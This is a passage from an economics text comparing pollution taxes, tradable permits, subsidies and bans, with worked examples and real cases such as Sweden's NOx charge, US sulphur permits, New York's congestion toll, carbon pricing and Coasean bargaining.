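This is $200 when every ton is worth the same and minus $400 in the other case. A limit is better when the harm changes more steeply than the cost of avoiding it, as may happen close to the point where a river becomes unfit for swimming. Uncertainty about the harm favours neither method unless it is linked to uncertainty about costs.

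The case for a tax is stronger when there are many firms, provided their cleanup costs are fairly independent of each other. A tax sets the same price for every firm, so those with low costs do most of the cleanup, whereas separate quotas may assign too much of it to firms with high costs. Tradable permits share this advantage, because a firm that can clean up cheaply will sell its permits to one that can't.

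Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, objected that Weitzman's limit does better than a tax only if the tax rate is fixed. In the river example, the authority could charge $50 for the next ton when the owner has removed 50 tons, and $3 more for each ton fewer he has removed. He would then remove 45 or 55 tons, exactly as he should, and the authority would need to know only the harm. Weitzman had considered such a schedule and rejected it as too complicated, but Kaplow and Shavell answered that people already read their income tax from a table.

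Kaplow and Shavell are surely right when there is only one mill. With five, the proper rate for each owner depends on what the other four release, which he won't know until the end of the week or month. Kaplow and Shavell expect that owners will get good at predicting the rate, much as they predict the price of wood, or that the authority will correct a fixed rate as it learns from the results. That may be good enough for harm that builds up slowly. But if one bad month can kill the fish, the authority can't correct its mistake in time, and Weitzman's argument for a limit still has force.

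The authority can also combine a tax with permits. Marc Roberts and Michael Spence proposed issuing permits, letting firms exceed them for a fee if cleaning up proves very expensive, and paying firms that clean up more than the permits require.

### Charges that meet a chosen standard

Baumol and Oates gave up on finding the perfect tax. They proposed that the authority choose a standard, such as a minimum level of oxygen in the river 99% of the time, then raise the charge on waste until the river meets it. The authority can check this by sampling the water, without having to put a money value on dead fish. *Efficiency without optimality*, a history of pollution pricing in the late 1960s, traces the use of uniform charges to meet a standard to Allen Kneese and Blair Bower, and the alternative, tradable permits, to John Dales.

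The charge meets the standard at the lowest cost, even if the standard is too strict or too lax. Suppose an old mill and a new one each release 10 tons of waste a day into a river, and removing a ton costs $100 at the old mill and $10 at the new one. Ordering each to remove 5 tons costs $550. If the authority instead charges $50 for each ton released, the new mill removes all 10 of its tons for $100, and the old mill pays the charge. Either way, 10 tons reach the river. In one real case that Baumol and Oates cite, Kneese and Bower estimated that uniform charges would have cost about half as much as direct controls.

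The proof doesn't require competition. It also holds for a monopolist, or for a firm that cares more about sales than profit, as long as the firm produces its output as cheaply as it can and has no power over the prices of its inputs. Baumol and Oates would still use such standards sparingly, where the harm is plainly serious and firms can reduce it without huge expense. In those cases, they thought it would be "a kind of perverse perfectionism" to refuse to act because the ideal tax isn't available.

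### Paying firms to stop

An authority could pay firms to pollute less instead of charging them for polluting. Paying an existing plant 10 cents for each pound of sulphur it keeps out of the air gives it the same incentive as a tax of 10 cents a pound, because either way each pound it emits costs the owner 10 cents. But payments raise profits and taxes lower them, so the two policies have different effects once new firms can enter.

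Suppose the only filter available in the example market costs 10 per unit and halves the harm from 40 to 20. Under a tax equal to the harm, every mill owner fits the filter because it saves him 20 per unit in tax. Each unit then costs 20 to make, 10 to filter and 20 in tax on the remaining harm. Because firms compete on price and anyone can open a mill, the price equals this total cost of 50. Buyers take 70 units at that price, and outsiders suffer 1,400 of damage.

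If the authority instead pays owners 20 a unit for the harm they remove, the owners fit the same filter, but each unit costs them 10 after the payment. At the old price of 20 they would make 10 on every unit, so newcomers build mills until the price falls to 10. Output rises to 110, above the 100 units sold with no policy, and damage is 2,200. If the lower price had more than doubled sales, the payments would have increased the total damage.

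Cropper and Oates describe a way round this that Gene Mumy suggested. Only existing firms would have a right to the payments, and they could sell that right or keep it after closing. New firms would pay the tax on everything they emit.

A badly designed tax can also produce the wrong number of firms. Carlton and Loury imagine a steel furnace that gives off smoke when it starts up, however much steel it then makes. Ten small plants do more harm than one large plant with the same total output, but under a tax per ton of steel, the ten plants together pay the same as the large one. The authority would have to add a fixed fee for each plant, or tax the smoke itself.

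### Who pays and who receives the money

With very many firms and no filter, the tax of 40 raises the price from 20 to 60, so buyers pay all of it. Buyers lose 3,200, outsiders gain 1,600, and the government collects 2,400, for a net gain of 800. The owners earn almost nothing with or without the tax. With four firms competing on quantity, the price rises by only 32, and each owner's profit falls from 400 to 144. In both cases, society benefits only if the government spends the revenue on something useful. If it wasted the 2,400 in the first case, the losses would exceed the gains.

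The firms change their behaviour because they have to pay the tax, whoever receives the money. The revenue would exactly cover the 2,400 of damage that outsiders still suffer after the tax, but Cropper and Oates warn against compensating people in proportion to their damage. Suppose a laundry loses $300 a year to smoke and could avoid it by paying $100 a year more in rent elsewhere. If the government pays for the damage, the laundry stays where it is, and society loses $200 a year more than if it had moved. A fixed payment that the laundry would keep after moving avoids this problem. The objection is also weaker for people who can do little to protect themselves, and fairness may be reason enough to pay them.

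### Production that moves out of reach

A tax on pollution can shift production to firms that the government can't tax. Suppose no filter exists, and mills across the border can deliver the same product for 35 a unit. Before the tax, domestic firms sell it for 20 and there are no imports. A tax of 40 a unit forces domestic firms to charge 60, so buyers switch to imports and take 85 units. If the foreign mills are just as dirty, total damage falls only from nearly 4,000 to 3,400. If they cause 50 of damage per unit, total damage rises to 4,250. Economists use the term "leakage" for this shift of pollution to places or firms outside the tax.

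Who suffers from leakage depends on the kind of harm. When a mill that pollutes a river moves abroad, the town it leaves gets cleaner water and a town on another river gets the waste. If the mill emits a greenhouse gas, the move protects nobody, because the gas warms the whole planet wherever it is released.

Cheap abatement makes leakage less likely. If the full filter costs 10, domestic firms can sell at 30 and undercut the imports without doing any harm. Otherwise, the government could charge importers for the harm as well. A charge of 40 would raise the cost of an imported unit to 75 and bring production back to the taxed firms, but the government would have to find out how much a foreign mill pollutes.

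## Where have pollution taxes and permits worked or failed?

In 1992 Sweden began charging power stations, factories and waste incinerators for the nitrogen oxides in their exhaust. These gases acidify soil and feed algae in lakes, so much of the harm falls on people who have no dealings with the polluter. The charge started at 40 kronor a kilogram and rose to 50 in 2008, according to the entry *Nitrogen Oxides (NOx) Charge* in the International Energy Agency's policy database.

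Plants that pay Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions must measure their exhaust continuously. The OECD's *Innovation Effects of the Swedish NOx Charge* explains that the equipment cost too much for small boilers, so Sweden covered only large plants, now those that produce at least 25 gigawatt hours of useful energy a year. Large plants might then have lost business to small ones that didn't pay, so Sweden gave the money back to the plants that had paid it, in proportion to the energy each produced.

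Suppose two plants each produce 100 gigawatt hours, and one emits 20 tonnes while the other emits 40. At 50 kronor a kilogram, they pay 1 million and 2 million kronor. Each gets back half the total, 1.5 million, so the cleaner plant gains half a million and the dirtier one loses the same amount. With only two plants, the refund weakens the incentive to cut emissions, because each plant gets back half of whatever it pays. With hundreds of plants, each gets back hardly any of its own payment, so every kilogram it avoids saves it nearly the full 50 kronor.

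The refund keeps firms' reason to clean up but removes their reason to produce less. In the example market, a filter costs 10 a unit and halves the harm. With a refunded tax, the price settles at 30 and buyers take 90 units. Outsiders suffer 1,800 of damage, compared with 1,400 under an ordinary tax and 2,200 when the authority pays firms to clean up. If no filter existed, the refund would cancel the tax, and neither output nor damage would change.

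Swedish plants could cut emissions by, for example, retuning burners or treating the flue gas, and their emissions per unit of energy roughly halved over the first two decades. The OECD calls the charge very effective. Another OECD summary, *The Swedish Tax on Nitrogen Oxide Emissions*, describes it as a supplement to existing regulation, so it is hard to say exactly how much of the fall the charge caused. The *Environmental Charge on Emissions of Nitrogen Oxides in Energy Production Act* (1990) also preceded the first bills by a year and a half, so some owners had probably started cleaning up before the official count began.

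### Sulphur permits in the United States

In 1990 Congress capped the sulphur dioxide that American power stations could release. The government issued tradable permits, mostly for free, that each covered one ton, and owners could save them for later years. The dirtiest 110 plants came under the cap in 1995 and nearly all the rest in 2000. As in Sweden, every plant had to monitor its emissions continuously. An owner without enough permits faced an automatic fine of $2,000 a ton (rising with inflation), while a permit usually cost a few hundred dollars.

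Between 1990 and 2004, power stations' sulphur emissions fell by more than a third, although they generated about a quarter more electricity from coal. In *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (2012), Schmalensee and Stavins judged that the system had performed well, but noted that railway deregulation deserved some of the credit. After Congress deregulated the railways in 1980, freight rates dropped and low-sulphur coal from Wyoming became cheap enough to burn in the Midwest, so some plants would have switched to it without any cap.

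That means the permits deserve less credit for the reduction, but it supports letting plant owners choose how to cut emissions. If Congress had ordered every plant to install a scrubber, which removes sulphur from the flue gas, the owners would have spent billions of dollars and got little benefit from the cheap clean coal.

Schmalensee and Stavins also say that the government did the right thing for the wrong reason. Congress wanted to stop acid rain from damaging lakes and forests, but most of the benefit turned out to be longer lives for people who breathed fewer fine particles. A cap based on acid rain alone was therefore too loose.

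The market for sulfur dioxide permits collapsed after the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to tighten the limit on emissions. A 2005 rule would have made plants in the eastern states hand over two permits for each ton, and the price of a permit rose above $1,500. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2008, because the Clean Air Act forbids each state to spoil the air of the states downwind, but a plant in a regional market could buy permits and keep polluting its neighbours. The court also found that the EPA had no power to change a permit's value. The agency's replacement rule, in 2011, set a separate limit for each state and issued new permits, so the old ones had almost no use. By 2012 they sold for less than a dollar.

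The air did not get dirtier as a result, because the newer rules were stricter than the old cap. But owners who had cleaned up early and saved their permits lost out. Owners who saw this happen may be slower to invest the next time a government creates a market.

### The Manhattan toll

Traffic is mainly a shared loss, since drivers slow each other down, while exhaust harms outsiders. New York's congestion charge, which began on 5 January 2025, gives some evidence about both. Most drivers pay $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at busy times, and cameras record who enters.

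The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the toll, found that 11% fewer vehicles entered the zone between January and October 2025, and that driving inside it fell 7.1% through September (MTA, *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report*, 2026). By November 2026 the agency put the fall in traffic at 15%, according to *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC* (Nessen, 2026).

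Speeds have improved less than one might expect from the counts. The MTA reports that they rose 4.6% across the zone and the toll-free highways along its edges combined, and 23% on the bridges and tunnels leading in during the morning rush. Slides from the Transportation Research Board show that trips entirely within the zone went from 8.45 to 8.50 miles an hour, a difference few passengers would notice. Drivers who used to queue at the tunnels seem to benefit most.

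Researchers disagree about whether New York City's congestion toll has made the air cleaner. Columbia Climate School's *Study Links NYC Congestion Pricing Policy to Cleaner Air In Lower Manhattan* (2026) describes a comparison of monitors inside and outside the toll zone, adjusted for weather and season. Fine-particle levels inside were about 13% lower than the outside trend would predict. The New York City Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* (2026) found no significant effect inside the zone. It used a site on the Van Wyck Expressway in Queens, where nobody expected the toll to change traffic, to predict what pollution would have been elsewhere without the toll.

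The department's result is easier to believe. Vehicles produce about 14% of the fine particles emitted in the city, so 11% fewer vehicles should cut emissions by about 1.5%. Even removing every vehicle would cut emissions by only about as much as the Columbia team attributes to the toll. The school cites the similarity between the 11% drop in vehicles and the 13% drop in particles as supporting evidence, but the two figures should be similar only if vehicles produced nearly all the particles. Different instruments may explain part of the disagreement. The Columbia team used real-time monitors, which the city places beside busy roads, where exhaust affects the readings more. The department relied mainly on samplers placed to measure air quality across a whole neighbourhood.

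Some people also feared that lorries would avoid the toll by driving through poorer districts. Lunsford (2026), in *South Bronx air quality worsens during first year of congestion pricing*, reports that 19 monitors there recorded a rise in fine particles of 0.22 micrograms per cubic metre. But the Health Department found slightly higher levels as far away as Connecticut and eastern Long Island that summer, so a rise this small could easily have been part of a regional increase. At its own sites near the Bronx expressways, the department found no increase it could attribute to the toll.

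The charge has reduced traffic but done little for air quality. This is roughly what one should expect, because drivers are charged for entering rather than for their exhaust, so someone in an electric car pays the same $9 as someone in an old diesel.

Attempts to stop the toll have also failed so far. The federal government tried to withdraw its approval in 2025, but a judge ruled against it in March 2026. In July, an appeals court refused two suburban counties' request to pause the toll (Uebelacker, 2026, *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll*). *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King* (Colon, 2026) describes the government's appeal of the March ruling, which was still pending in November. A week after Colon's article, the federal government offered other cities $100 million in grants that they could spend on their own tolls.

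The revenue from New York's congestion toll probably helped the toll survive. It raised over $550 million net in its first year, and the MTA is using it to support $15 billion of transit projects. Anyone who wants to abolish the toll has to explain to subway riders which projects they would lose.

### What carbon prices have achieved

More than 70 governments, from cities to the European Union, have put a price on carbon dioxide through a tax or permits. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) searched nearly 17,000 articles for studies that measured what happened afterwards, and found 80, covering 21 schemes. Most of these studies compare how emissions changed after the price began in places or firms that paid it with how they changed in similar ones that did not.

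In 17 of the schemes, emissions were significantly lower than they would have been without the price, by between 5% and 21%. The average across schemes was 10.4%. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so the team also looked at only the estimates precise enough to detect an effect of realistic size. Those gave a range of 4% to 15% and an average of 6.8%, which is probably the better estimate.

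Higher prices did not go with bigger reductions across countries:

| Scheme | Average price per tonne (2010 US dollars) | Estimated fall in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Power stations in the north-eastern US | 3 | 21% |
| Eight Chinese pilot markets | under 8 | 13.1% |
| British Columbia's carbon tax | 18 | 5.4% |
| European Union permits | 20 | 7.3% |

The price still matters, but other conditions also differed between these schemes. China had cheap ways to cut emissions that Europe had already used. In the north-eastern states, permits arrived just as shale gas was becoming cheap enough to replace coal. A price of $3 a tonne seems unlikely to have caused the whole fall in emissions there, even though states without permits had access to cheap gas too. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues point out that the few studies of price changes within a scheme find that emissions fall further when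 the price goes up.

The evidence has other weaknesses. Nearly half the studies had a medium or high risk of bias, and more than 50 schemes had no usable evaluation. Leakage can also make a price look more effective than it is. If a factory that pays the price loses an order to one that doesn't, some pollution moves from the first to the second, and a study comparing the two factories counts that shift as a reduction.

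Most of these prices were far below the damage the emissions caused. In 2023 the EPA estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of harm, or roughly $160 in 2010 dollars. Sweden's carbon tax on transport and heating averaged $103, which was fairly close, but the European price was about an eighth of that estimate and the north-eastern price about a fiftieth.

How well a low tax works depends on the cost of cleaning up. In the example market, if a filter costing 10 removes all the harm, every firm will fit it under a tax of 12, just as it would under the full 40. Under a tax of 8, no firm fits the filter, so the price rises by 8, buyers take 8% fewer units, and damage falls by 8%. Carbon dioxide comes from thousands of activities, some very cheap to change and some very expensive, so a low carbon price produces only the cheap changes. Reductions of 5% or 10% are consistent with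 that.

### Repeal in Australia and Canada

In July 2012 Australia began charging a few hundred large emitters A$23 a tonne for their carbon emissions, and cut income taxes and raised benefits to compensate households. Julia Gillard, the prime minister, had said before the 2010 election that she would not introduce a carbon tax. Her opponents repeatedly reminded voters of this, won the 2013 election on a promise to abolish the charge, and abolished it in July 2014.

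Australia's carbon price lasted only two years, which was too short to learn much about its effects. The Australian studies that Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found all had a high risk of bias, probably partly because there was no closely matching country without a carbon price to compare Australia with. Firms that expected the charge to disappear would also have had little reason to buy equipment that takes ten years to pay for itself.

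Canada's charge on household fuels lasted longer. It began in 2019 at C$20 a tonne, in the provinces that had no equivalent, and reached C$80 in 2024, or almost 18 cents on a litre of petrol. The government returned about 90% of the money to households as a payment that didn't depend on how much fuel they used, so a family that drove less kept the saving. Most households got back more than they paid directly. The charge was still unpopular, and the opposition campaigned to "axe the tax". In March 2025 the new prime minister, Mark Carney, whose party had introduced the charge, set the rate to zero from 1 April. British Columbia dropped its own consumer tax the same day, after nearly 17 years.

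Canada's carbon tax lost public support partly because voters didn't understand the rebate. Drivers saw the tax every time they filled up, while the refund arrived four times a year as a bank deposit that many people didn't connect with it. The government also weakened its own case in 2023 by exempting heating oil for three years. The exemption mostly helped the Atlantic provinces, and people elsewhere who heated with gas could reasonably ask why they still had to pay.

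Canada kept its carbon price for large industrial plants, which pay only for emissions above a benchmark for each unit of output. Owners whose plants emit less than the benchmark earn credits they can sell. This is very similar to the Swedish system, but uses a fixed benchmark instead of the average. Cleaner firms make money under both systems, so part of the industry has a reason to defend the policy. A 2025 review for the Nordic Council of Ministers found that acceptance by the public and industry was strongly linked to agreement between political parties, which in turn made such policies more stable.

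### Ships that can change their flag

No single country can easily tax a ship's emissions at sea. Owners can register their ships in Panama or Liberia and refuel wherever fuel is cheapest. The European Union charges ships that call at its ports, but most voyages don't stop in Europe. Only the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency, sets rules that cover nearly every ship.

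In April 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization approved a draft system that would have set two limits, one stricter than the other, on the greenhouse gases from each unit of energy in a ship's fuel. Ships would have paid $100 for each tonne emitted between the two limits and $380 for each tonne above the looser one. Large ships already report the fuel they burn, so measurement was not a serious obstacle. But in October 2025 a group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia got the final vote postponed for a year.

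Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, reported that the plan came through the September 2026 round of talks largely intact. But on 4 December the members deferred the decision again. Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reports that negotiators will work from a new text next April, under which the rules would take effect in 2029 and ships would first have to comply in 2030.

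The new text is also weaker. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), it starts with a single limit and leaves open how strict that will be. Shipping companies that fail to meet it could invest in green shipping projects instead of paying into a common fund, and could earn a return on the investment. A delegate told Carbon Brief that nobody really knows how this is supposed to work.

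The shipowners did not block the plan, and their main association, the International Chamber of Shipping, said it was disappointed by the delay. This fits the example market, since each owner's rivals would have had to pay the charge too. The association fears regional charges that apply to some ships but not others. Much of the opposition came from oil-producing states, which would sell less oil under the plan.

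### Why two bans worked

Governments have almost eliminated some pollutants by banning them. Lead in petrol is probably the best-known case. Refiners added it from the 1920s to stop engines knocking, and it damaged the brains of children who breathed the exhaust. American refiners had to offer unleaded petrol from the mid-1970s, because lead ruins the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet other pollution rules. In 1985 the EPA cut the permitted amount of lead by about 90% within a year, and in 1996 the US completely banned leaded petrol for road vehicles. The average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990.

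Refiners could raise the octane of petrol without lead for a cent or two a gallon, and governments could enforce a ban by testing fuel at a few refineries rather than the exhaust of every car. Countries didn't need a treaty, because most of the lead settles near the road, so a ban protects a country's own children whatever its neighbours do. But this also left slow countries under no pressure to hurry. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021. By the end, only one company, the British firm Innospec, made the lead additive for cars. In 2010 it admitted bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it.

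CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, were a harder problem. They thin the ozone layer, which screens out ultraviolet light over the whole planet, so a country that gave them up would have gained little if production had moved next door. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production on a timetable and later to end it. They also agreed not to trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty. Each new member left outsiders with fewer places to buy or sell the chemicals, which made staying out more expensive. Poorer countries got ten extra years and a fund to help pay for the change, and eventually every member of the United Nations joined.

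CFCs were easier to phase out because a few companies made nearly all of them, with DuPont alone making about a quarter, and those companies were also best placed to sell the substitutes. DuPont had resisted regulation for years, but in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Unlike a mill owner, who gets no new product to sell by giving up dumping waste, DuPont could replace a cheap chemical with a more expensive one of its own and count on the law to keep cheaper rivals out.

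Monitoring stations also made it possible to detect cheating from a distance. After 2012 they picked up an unexplained rise in emissions of one type of CFC. Researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China, where factories were using the chemical to make insulating foam. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down.

These bans were combined with tradable permits or taxes. American refiners could sell each other the right to use lead while the limit was coming down, and from 1990 the United States taxed CFCs as well as restricting them. Each ban also had exceptions for uses that lacked a substitute. Asthma inhalers contained CFCs for years after refrigerator makers had stopped using them, and many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

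A ban makes sense when the right amount of the pollutant is close to zero and a regulator can name the few uses that deserve more time. No regulator could write that list for carbon dioxide, because it would have to include most of the world's steel, cement and aviation. A price on emissions makes the list unnecessary, because each firm decides whether to cut its emissions or pay. But a ban has a political advantage that economists may have underrated. Once the refineries have converted, drivers see no separate charge for the ban, and hardly anyone would profit from reversing it. With a tax, people keep paying every week for as long as any pollution remains, and an opposition party can always offer to repeal it.

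### What the working cases had in common

The remedies worked where an authority could measure the harm at a manageable number of points, such as a chimney, a refinery or a bridge. The owners also had an affordable way to reduce the harm, although they did not always know what it would be when the law passed. For example, Congress was not relying on low-sulfur Wyoming coal when it created sulfur dioxide permits in 1990.

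The authority also had to regulate all the serious competitors, or stop unregulated ones from taking business from the rest. Sweden could not measure emissions from its small boilers, so it used the refund to protect the large plants that competed with them. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that had not joined. Shipping has a body that can regulate all the serious competitors, but it needs the consent of governments that would lose money from the rule.

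Canada met these three conditions fairly well and still lost its consumer carbon charge, so a policy also needs people who want it to continue. When the harm is a shared loss, the people who pay also get part of the benefit. Nessen quotes the MTA's chairman as saying that New York drivers have warmed to the toll because they value the time it saves them. Canadian drivers who paid the carbon charge saw no noticeable climate benefit in return. Most of the people it protected live in other countries or have yet to be born, so they could not vote in Canada in 2025. When the harm falls on outsiders like these, support has to come from people who gain in some other way, such as the owners of the cleaner Swedish plants, New York's subway riders or the makers of a substitute.

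## When can bargaining remove the harm?

Unlike a tax, a private deal doesn't need a legislature to pass it or voters who will keep it. Suppose the last ton a mill owner produces each day earns him $5 and costs the town below the mills $20. The town could pay him $10 to give up that ton, but it would not pay enough to stop an earlier ton that earns him $40.

Economists call this Coasean bargaining, a private deal between those who cause a harm and those who suffer it. The deal starts from a settled legal right, here the owner's right to pollute. If the town had a right to clean water instead, the owner would have to pay the town for permission to pollute. He could afford this for the earlier ton but not for the last, so he would make the same amount of paper.

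### The rancher and the farmer

Coase worked this out using the example of a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farm and eat the crop, which sells for $1 a ton. One steer destroys 1 ton a year, two destroy 3, three destroy 6, and four destroy 10. The third steer therefore adds $3 of damage a year.

Suppose the first two steers earn more than the damage they do, but the third adds only $2 to the rancher's profit and destroys $3 of the farmer's crops. If the rancher has to pay for lost crops, he won't keep the third steer. If he doesn't have to pay, the farmer can offer him $2.50 to give it up, and he will accept. He keeps two steers under either rule, because turning down a payment costs him as much as making one. If the third steer earned him $4, he would keep it under either rule, because the farmer would offer at most $3.

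Sometimes the cheapest solution is for the victim to give up the activity being harmed. Suppose the farmer spends $10 growing a crop worth $12, and the cattle destroy $3 of it. A rancher who is liable for the damage would pay the farmer up to $3 to leave the land unplanted, and the farmer would accept anything over the $2 profit from the crop. A rancher with four or more steers would do better to put up a fence, which costs $9 a year.

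The law still decides who pays. If the rancher is liable, he keeps two steers and pays the farmer $3 for the lost crops, so the farmer loses nothing. If the rancher isn't liable, the farmer loses the $3 and also pays $2.50 to get rid of the third steer, which leaves him $5.50 worse off each year. The herd is the same size in both cases, but the farmer may reasonably care more about the $5.50 than about the size of the herd.

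### The confectioner and the doctor

Coase took his other well-known pair of neighbours from an 1879 English case, *Sturges v Bridgman*. A London confectioner had used two large mortars in his kitchen, one of them for more than 60 years. A doctor moved in behind him and, eight years later, built a consulting room against the kitchen wall. The noise kept the doctor from listening to his patients' chests. He sued, and the court ordered the confectioner to stop using the mortars.

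The judges thought they were deciding how the land would be used. Coase argued that they were, but only if bargaining would cost the parties more than they could gain from it. Suppose keeping the mortars in place was worth £200 to the confectioner, and the doctor could move his consulting room for £100. After losing the case, the confectioner could pay the doctor £150 for his consent and keep working. If the confectioner had won, he would also have kept working, but the doctor would have received nothing.

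The legal scholar Brian Simpson attacked Coase's reading of the case in 1996, and Coase replied. *What Did Ronald Coase Know about the Law of Tort?* (Campbell and Klaes, 2016) explains that Simpson hoped to expose ethical and theoretical faults in Coase's whole approach. The arithmetic holds whether or not Coase understood the case, but people who have just fought a lawsuit may not want to trade. Ward Farnsworth, another legal scholar, asked lawyers about 20 American nuisance cases and found that the parties had not bargained after judgment in any of them. Some winners probably valued the right more than the losers did, so they had no deal to make. But the lawyers mostly blamed bad feeling between the parties and a dislike of selling the right for cash.

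### Coase's own doubts

Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". The parties have to find each other, explain what they want, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. Economists call the costs of doing this transaction costs. If a deal between the confectioner and the doctor would gain them £100 but cost £120 to arrange, they won't make it, and the court's ruling will decide how they use the land.

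Coase suggested other arrangements for such cases. One firm could buy both properties, and its manager would weigh the cattle against the crops without negotiating. The government could regulate the harm. People could put up with the harm if every remedy would cost more than it saved. Coase thought economists overrated regulation, but he expected it to do relatively well against smoke, which affects so many people that private deals are expensive.

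His name nevertheless became attached to the case in which bargaining is free. George Stigler, a Chicago economist, coined the term "Coase theorem" in 1966. Medema (2020) notes in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* that nearly any economist could state the theorem, but that their statements would differ in both assumptions and conclusions. Bar-Gill and Engel (2016), in *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights*, give a version with five conditions:

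1. Property rights are perfect.
2. Courts enforce every contract perfectly.
3. Transaction costs are zero.
4. Everyone knows what everyone else wants.
5. Everyone is rational.

If all five conditions hold, the legal starting point affects who gets what, but not whether the outcome is efficient. To conclude that the outcome is also the same whoever holds the right, we must also assume that people's wealth doesn't affect what they will pay or accept.

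Pairs of people bargain well in the laboratory. *Environmental applications of the Coase Theorem* (Deryugina, Moore and Tol, 2021) reviews experiments in which one person had the right to choose the payoffs and the other could offer money for a different choice. When both knew the payoffs, 89.5% of decisions in the first such study gave the best joint result, and a later version reached 97%. Success was much less common when people had limited information or when two of them held the right jointly. Bar-Gill and Engel found that property rights had only a limited effect on efficiency. Hidden information and larger numbers of people may therefore be more serious obstacles than unclear rights, at least in a laboratory where the experimenter enforces the deal.

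### A hundred victims and one filter

Suppose a factory's smoke does $500 of damage, and a filter that would stop it costs $100. If all the damage falls on one hotel, the hotel's owner will buy the filter and be $400 better off. If the damage falls on 100 residents who lose $5 each, they could buy the filter for $1 each, but every resident would prefer the others to pay.

The residents might all pledge $1 on the condition that nobody pays unless everyone does. A resident who refused would then lose clean air worth $5 to save $1. But the other 99 could still buy the filter without him for $1.01 each, and they would be foolish not to. He knows this, so he doesn't believe their threat to give up.

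Dixit and Olson (2000) generalized this argument in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* They kept the assumption that participants bargain perfectly, but dropped the unstated assumption that everyone affected participates. In their model, each person first decides alone whether to take part.

In the filter example, 20 residents would only break even by buying the filter, so suppose it takes 21, who each pay $4.76 and gain 24 cents. If exactly 21 attend the meeting, none of them would gain by staying at home, because the other 20 wouldn't buy the filter. But each would rather be among the 79 who breathe clean air without paying. If everyone reasons alike and nobody knows who else is coming, each resident attends with a probability of at most about 1.3%, so 21 almost never turn up. If an evening at home is worth more than 24 cents, staying there is the best choice whatever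 the others do. Dixit and Olson found that outcomes could range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but that even very small transaction costs eliminated the efficient outcome.

Faster negotiation, perhaps by AI agents acting for the residents, could save them the evening, but they would still want to be among the 79. Even shutting out those who don't pay may not be enough. In *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011) studied facilities that can turn people away, such as a swimming club. They found cases in which some people did better by letting others build the club and negotiating for admission afterwards, and the only possible outcome was inefficient.

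If each resident can afford only 50 cents, together they can raise at most $50, and the factory will keep smoking even though the damage is five times the price of the filter. The $5 here is the amount that would compensate a resident for the smoke, which can be far more than she can pay to stop it. If the residents had a right to clean air, the factory would have to pay them $500 or buy the filter for $100, so it would buy the filter. When victims are poor, who starts with the legal right can determine whether the smoke stops as well as who pays.

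A government can avoid the free-rider problem by making everyone contribute. Deryugina and colleagues describe how the city council of Santa Maria, California, taxed residents near a foul-smelling cattle feedlot and paid the owner to close it. However, paying polluters to stop can attract new ones, as it did in the example market.

### Ten factories that must all agree

Polluters can also block a deal by holding out for more money. Suppose a town council has $500 to spend on clean air, and ten factories each need a $10 filter. The air will clear only if all ten install one. If the council pays nine owners $10 each, the tenth can ask for nearly all the remaining money, because the other nine filters are useless without his. Each owner therefore wants to sign last. If each demands $60, the total is $600, which exceeds the council's budget, and there is no deal even though the filters cost only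 $100 in total.

The council could offer each owner $20 if all ten sign by Friday. An owner who refuses gives up a profit of $10. That should persuade him to sign if he is sure the council will stop negotiating after Friday, but on Monday the council would still gain by offering him more.

An owner's power to hold out depends on how the damage adds up. If every factory did $50 of damage regardless of what the others did, the tenth filter would be worth $50, the same as the first. The council could buy nine filters and leave the tenth factory without one, so its owner would have no special power.

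Giving the right to the victims can create the same problem in reverse. Suppose no filter exists, and a factory that earns $1,000 does $5 of harm to each of 100 residents. The factory should stay open, since it could compensate the residents in full and still have $500 left. But if every resident has a veto, any of them can hold out for far more than $5.

### When each side hides what it would accept

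Even two people may fail to agree if neither knows what a deal is worth to the other. Only the doctor knows how much he values quiet, and only the confectioner knows what it would cost to move the mortars. Each has a reason to mislead the other. The doctor can claim that the noise hardly bothers him, and the confectioner can claim that moving would ruin him.

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that bargaining can fail when the parties don't know each other's preferences, even if the theorem's other conditions hold. If the two parties' ranges of possible values overlap, so that nobody can be sure beforehand whether a deal is worthwhile, no voluntary method of bargaining secures every worthwhile deal without money from outside.

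The loss need not be large. Suppose quiet is equally likely to be worth any amount from £0 to £100, and moving the mortars is equally likely to cost any amount in that range. Even with the best bargaining method, the two men agree only when quiet is worth at least £25 more than the move costs. They miss 44% of the worthwhile deals, but these are the least valuable ones, so they lose only about 16% of the possible gain. If both know that quiet is worth at least £60 and that moving costs at most £40, they can settle on £50 every time.

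George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that hidden information hinders bargaining much more in a large group. Suppose each resident's loss from the smoke could be anything from $0 to $10, and only she knows the figure. The filter costs $1 a head. In a big town, one resident's answer hardly affects whether the town gets a filter, so she can say that her loss is almost nothing and expect to pay almost nothing. As the town grows and the cost per head stays the same, it becomes nearly certain that the filter is worth buying, but the chance that everyone will agree to pay for it falls towards zero. This happens even though all the residents take part in the bargaining, unlike in Dixit and Olson's model.

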